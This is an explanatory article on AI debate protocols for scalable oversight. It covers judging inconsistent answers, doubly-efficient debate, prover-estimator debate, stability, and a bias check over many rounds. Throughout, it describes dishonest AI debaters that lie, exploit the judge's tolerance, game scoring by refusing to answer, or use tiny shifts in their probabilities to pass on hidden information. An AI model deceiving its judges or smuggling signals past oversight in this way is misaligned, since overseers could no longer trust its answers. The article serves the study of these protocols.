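In this example, a judge who sees only one conflicting quotation would catch nearly every dishonest debater, but would also suspect 65% of the honest ones. A judge who knows how many conflicts there were could ignore one or two, and would then suspect only 7% of honest debaters while still catching 95% of dishonest ones. Exactly one conflict in ten is about 40 times as likely to come from an honest debater as from a dishonest one.

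The dishonest debater can't easily exploit this tolerance. To use one meaning in the main thread, it needs most of its copies to give that meaning too, and the honest debater can then attack the step that fails. A dishonest debater that keeps to one false story also gains nothing from the count, because its answers don't conflict.

The judge would need the count for every question, including those the questioner decided not to use. Otherwise the questioner could ask about five claims and reveal only the worst set of answers. Someone would also have to decide which answers conflict. That is easy for yes-or-no answers, but two definitions can use different words and mean the same thing.

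Disclosing a correction doesn't protect the debater, because nearly all the old copies will defend the old answer. The judge would see all ten copies contradict the new answer. Their agreement with one another suggests that the debater changed its mind rather than making up answers as it went along. But a liar that prepared one story and then abandoned it would produce the same pattern.

### Explaining a change and giving up what depended on it

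An honest debater currently has to explain an apparent contradiction in the space meant for its argument. It would do better with a separate reply of about 200 characters, which the judge would read next to the quotations. A separate reply would also stop the dishonest debater from making accusations just to use up its opponent's space.

A free reply would also help liars unless it committed them to something. A rule could require the debater to choose one meaning or one answer and apply it to its whole argument. The honest debater could do this with "weight", but a dishonest debater that took the word to mean the weight of the ice alone would have to drop its claim that the water spills over. Backtracking commits human debaters in a similar way.

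To correct an answer, the debater would withdraw it along with any claim that depended on it. After admitting that the iceberg sits lower than it first said, an honest debater can still defend its conclusion about the water level, which doesn't depend on the withdrawn answer. A liar may invent a new argument, but it can't return to the old one when the opponent attacks the replacement.

### Recording what the debater learned

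The transcript could also record what new information led to a revision. In the iceberg example, this might be a calculation of how much ice is above the water before and after the air escapes. The system would give an old copy of the debater this calculation, but nothing else from the later debate, and repeat the question. If the copy also changed its answer, the judge would have some evidence that the calculation caused the revision.

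An objection contains information about the iceberg, but it also reveals which claim the opponent is attacking. A clever, dishonest copy could use this to work out the convenient answer and switch to it. Giving the copy a neutral statement of the calculation instead of the objection would make this harder, though not impossible.

Sometimes a debater finds its own mistake by thinking for longer, so there is no new objection to record. The system could give old copies of the debater more time to think and ask them again. If most of them reached the corrected answer, this would support the debater's explanation, but it would not prove honesty, because dishonest copies could also use the time to find a better lie.

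The record should make honest revisions easier to defend without excusing every recorded revision. New information almost always appears between rounds, so a liar can nearly always name something it supposedly learned. The judge therefore needs to check whether the information supports the new answer and whether the rest of the argument still holds.

### Charging for failed challenges

A debater that loses nothing when an accusation fails will accuse its opponent whenever it can, so it seems sensible to penalize failed accusations. Barnes and Christiano introduced a related rule to stop debates from going in circles, in which a debater had to pay to choose the next topic. If neither debater was willing to pay, the debate ended, and if both were, the system chose one at random. The payment was due whether or not the choice worked out, and it did not apply to accusations of inconsistency.

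A large penalty for failed accusations could discourage an honest debater more than a dishonest one. Suppose a win is worth one point and a successful accusation wins the debate. If an accusation fails, the accuser loses 0.8 points, but its chance of winning is otherwise unaffected. A dishonest debater that expects to win 20% of the time without making an accusation should make one if it has more than a 50% chance of success. An honest debater that already expects to win 80% of the time has less to gain, so it should accuse only if its chance of success is above 80%, and it might let a real contradiction pass.

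A smaller penalty for unjustified challenges would reduce this problem, but it would deter only weak accusations. If the judge often mistakes a harmless inconsistency for a lie, the dishonest debater will rarely be penalized. The penalty therefore works best when something more reliable than the judge's impression determines whether a challenge was justified.

### Allowing a margin of error

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* describes a protocol that decides challenges by sampling. It extends the theorem for fixed human judgements to judgements that vary.

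Debater A works through a task one step at a time. Where a step needs a human judgement, A states the probability that a person would say yes. The debaters then pick yes or no at random with that probability, and A continues from there. Debater B can stop the process if it thinks A's probability is wrong. The judge samples the disputed judgement many times and compares the share of yes answers with A's probability. If the gap reaches a set margin, A loses. Otherwise A wins, so B loses the whole debate if its challenge is mistaken.

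The protocol uses copies to make the random choices fair. Each debater asks a copy of the other for a random number, and the fractional part of their sum decides between yes and no. Neither side can control the result as long as the other chooses its number at random.

The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. A leaves out one study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If B challenges this, human raters examine the study, and A wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%. A yes-or-no answer could not have expressed this disagreement among the raters.

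The required margin depends on how much small errors could affect the final answer. The theorem uses a **Lipschitz condition** with a constant *K*. If every judgement probability changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer must change by less than *K* times that amount. The protocol then sets three numbers:

- *d* is 150*K*, rounded up.
- The margin is 1/(4*d*).
- The judge takes 192*d*² × ln 100 samples.

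If *K* is 1, then *d* is 150 and the margin is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. In the caffeine example, A would be safe if the sampled share were between about 74.8% and 75.2%. To settle one challenge, the judge would need 192 × 150² × ln 100 samples, or about 19.9 million. At one minute per sample, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 166 years.

The honest debater also estimates its probabilities by sampling, using its own predictions of human judgements. Its estimate and the judge's will each usually be within half the margin of the true probability, so they should differ by less than the full margin. With *K* = 1, the small errors that the protocol allows can change the probability of the final answer by at most 1/150. The theorem still guarantees only that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result would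 raise this figure.

These numbers come from a proof, and a practical version could probably use fewer samples. But even a margin of ten percentage points, which is far too loose for the theorem when *K* is 1, would need about 5,500 samples by the same formula. At the margin the theorem requires, increasing *K* from 1 to 10 would raise the number of samples a hundredfold, to about 2 billion. For a task with *T* steps, *K* can be as large as a fixed multiple of *T*.

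In principle, the protocol protects hedging well, because a debater who says 75% survives a challenge if that estimate is accurate, but loses if it is dishonest and 95% of people would say yes. But the protocol has no procedure for revising an earlier probability, and it measures what people would say instead of what is true. If most people wrongly believed that the iceberg would float as before, an honest debater would have to predict that belief.

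### When one debater gives only probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, stating uncertainty is one debater's whole task. The prover answers a question and divides its argument into smaller claims. The estimator gives only probabilities and doesn't have to say where a mistake is. The debate works as follows:

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator states a probability for the claim under discussion.
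2. The prover says whether this estimate is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into smaller ones.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover chooses one of these claims for the next round.
5. In the last round, human judgement settles the remaining claim.

The prover earns a reward when the estimator's probabilities are inconsistent with each other or don't match the final judgement. It must name the direction of the error, and it loses reward if it gets the direction wrong. The estimator receives the opposite reward.

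This solves the problem with the two prime counts, where an honest debater knows the total is wrong but not which count is. The estimator can give each count a 50% chance of being right and both together a 0% chance. If the prover claims that the estimate for one count is too low, it gains 0.5 points when that count is right and loses 0.5 when it is wrong (before any weighting for the round). A prover that doesn't know which count is wrong gains nothing on average.

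The protocol is also more tolerant of revisions than a rule that penalises every inconsistency. Suppose the estimator first gives a claim a 60% chance, then sees the smaller claims and gives probabilities that imply 70%. The prover has to say whether 60% is too high or too low before the estimator revises, so it gains from this change only if it said "too low". The prover can't gain on average if the estimator's revisions are as likely to go up as down by the same amount, but it will beat an estimator that always starts too low and moves up when challenged.

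A dishonest estimator might try to avoid being caught by giving every claim a 50% chance. But a prover that knows a claim is true can say that 50% is too low and keep following the mistaken estimates until the judge settles one. The rewards grow with each round, so the reward for catching the estimator late can outweigh the prover's earlier losses.

### Why the argument has to be stable

The honest prover can still lose if its argument is too fragile. Suppose it has a correct argument with 30 steps, all of which must be right. A dishonest estimator gives each step a 97% chance of being right, but says that no two steps would ever be wrong together. That puts the chance of a mistake somewhere at 30 × 3%, or 90%. The estimator has rejected the whole argument while being only three points off on each step, so the prover gains very little by challenging any one of them.

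The protocol therefore needs **stability**, measured by a number ρ. If each smaller claim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most probability ρ × ε of being wrong, however the errors are related. For the 30-step argument, ρ is 30.

Arguments from many pieces of evidence can be more stable. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. About 100 of those 400, or a quarter, would have to be overturned before the majority disappeared. If each has a 1% chance of being overturned, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4% (ρ = 4), even if the studies tend to fail together.

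The difference strongly affects training, because the number of debates needed to see a useful gap in rewards grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. Ignoring constant factors, five-round debates would require about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 and 24 million when ρ is 30.

The theorem's guarantee that an honest prover can win requires a stable argument. An honest estimator can defeat a false argument even if it is unstable, using only moderately more computation than the prover. The protocol therefore rejects some correct answers to avoid accepting false ones. For example, an honest expert whose only argument is a long proof could lose. The paper suggests that future protocols might check mathematical claims by computer instead.

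The July 2026 version of the paper also corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the earlier definition of stability. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, had criticised part of the earlier version for assuming that pieces of evidence were independent. Its author said that no expert had checked the criticism. The corrected definition covers errors that occur together, but is harder for an argument to meet.

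Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* before the correction. Barnes replied that she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should greatly change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments were a problem.

### A first attempt at training

The protocol also depends on training being able to produce a good estimator. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train one using Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights and reading-comprehension questions about long passages. They used the Brier score, another proper scoring rule, which penalises the squared difference between a stated probability and the truth.

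The estimator's probabilities didn't reliably get closer to how often claims were true. The smallest model's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover barely changed during training. In a published debate with the 3-billion-weight model, the estimator gave every claim close to a 50% chance, and the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the original one.

An estimator that doesn't know the answer is right to say 50%, but this doesn't help the judge, and a proper scoring rule can't give the estimator knowledge it lacks.

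Guan and Hou didn't regard their result as a refutation of the protocol. Their models were small, their debates were short, and they checked the final claims with larger models, whose answers were noisy. They also didn't test deliberately obfuscated arguments.

In a comparison they ran without training, some debates received a perfect Brier score because the estimator had failed to give a valid probability. If a rule that scores hedges had the same flaw during training, a debater could get the best score by refusing to answer.

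### Looking for a persistent bias

A newer check looks at a series of probabilities instead of a single one. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (September 2026) showed that a debater can win with accurate answers while using tiny changes in its probabilities to pass on other information. They designed the check for that problem, not for unfairly punished revisions.

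In one example, a debater arguing that a bridge is unsafe also wants to suggest that poor maintenance caused the damage, though nobody has asked about this. It can choose or slightly adjust its evidence to point to maintenance while still proving that the bridge is unsafe. In the mathematical version, the debater shifts each probability by too little for the normal margin to catch. Over many rounds, these shifts can reveal a lot.

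The new check averages the differences between the debater's probabilities and the sampled human judgements over the last *N* rounds. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, while a consistent bias remains. The debater loses if the average difference reaches 1/(4*d*√*N*). With *K* = 1 and a window of 100 rounds, this limit is 1/6,000, a tenth of the limit for a single round. The judge does more work because it must check the whole window.

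The check adds another way to lose while keeping the original one, so an honest debater can still lose because of a large mistake in one round. But comparing a series of answers with an outside standard is fairer than comparing two selected quotations with each other, because a correction that moves an answer closer to the standard reduces the measured error.

It would be risky to copy the idea without the outside standard, for example by suspecting any debater whose revisions always help its own side. New information should often help an honest debater that is defending the right answer, so a judge who punished one-sided revisions could punish that debater for learning the truth.
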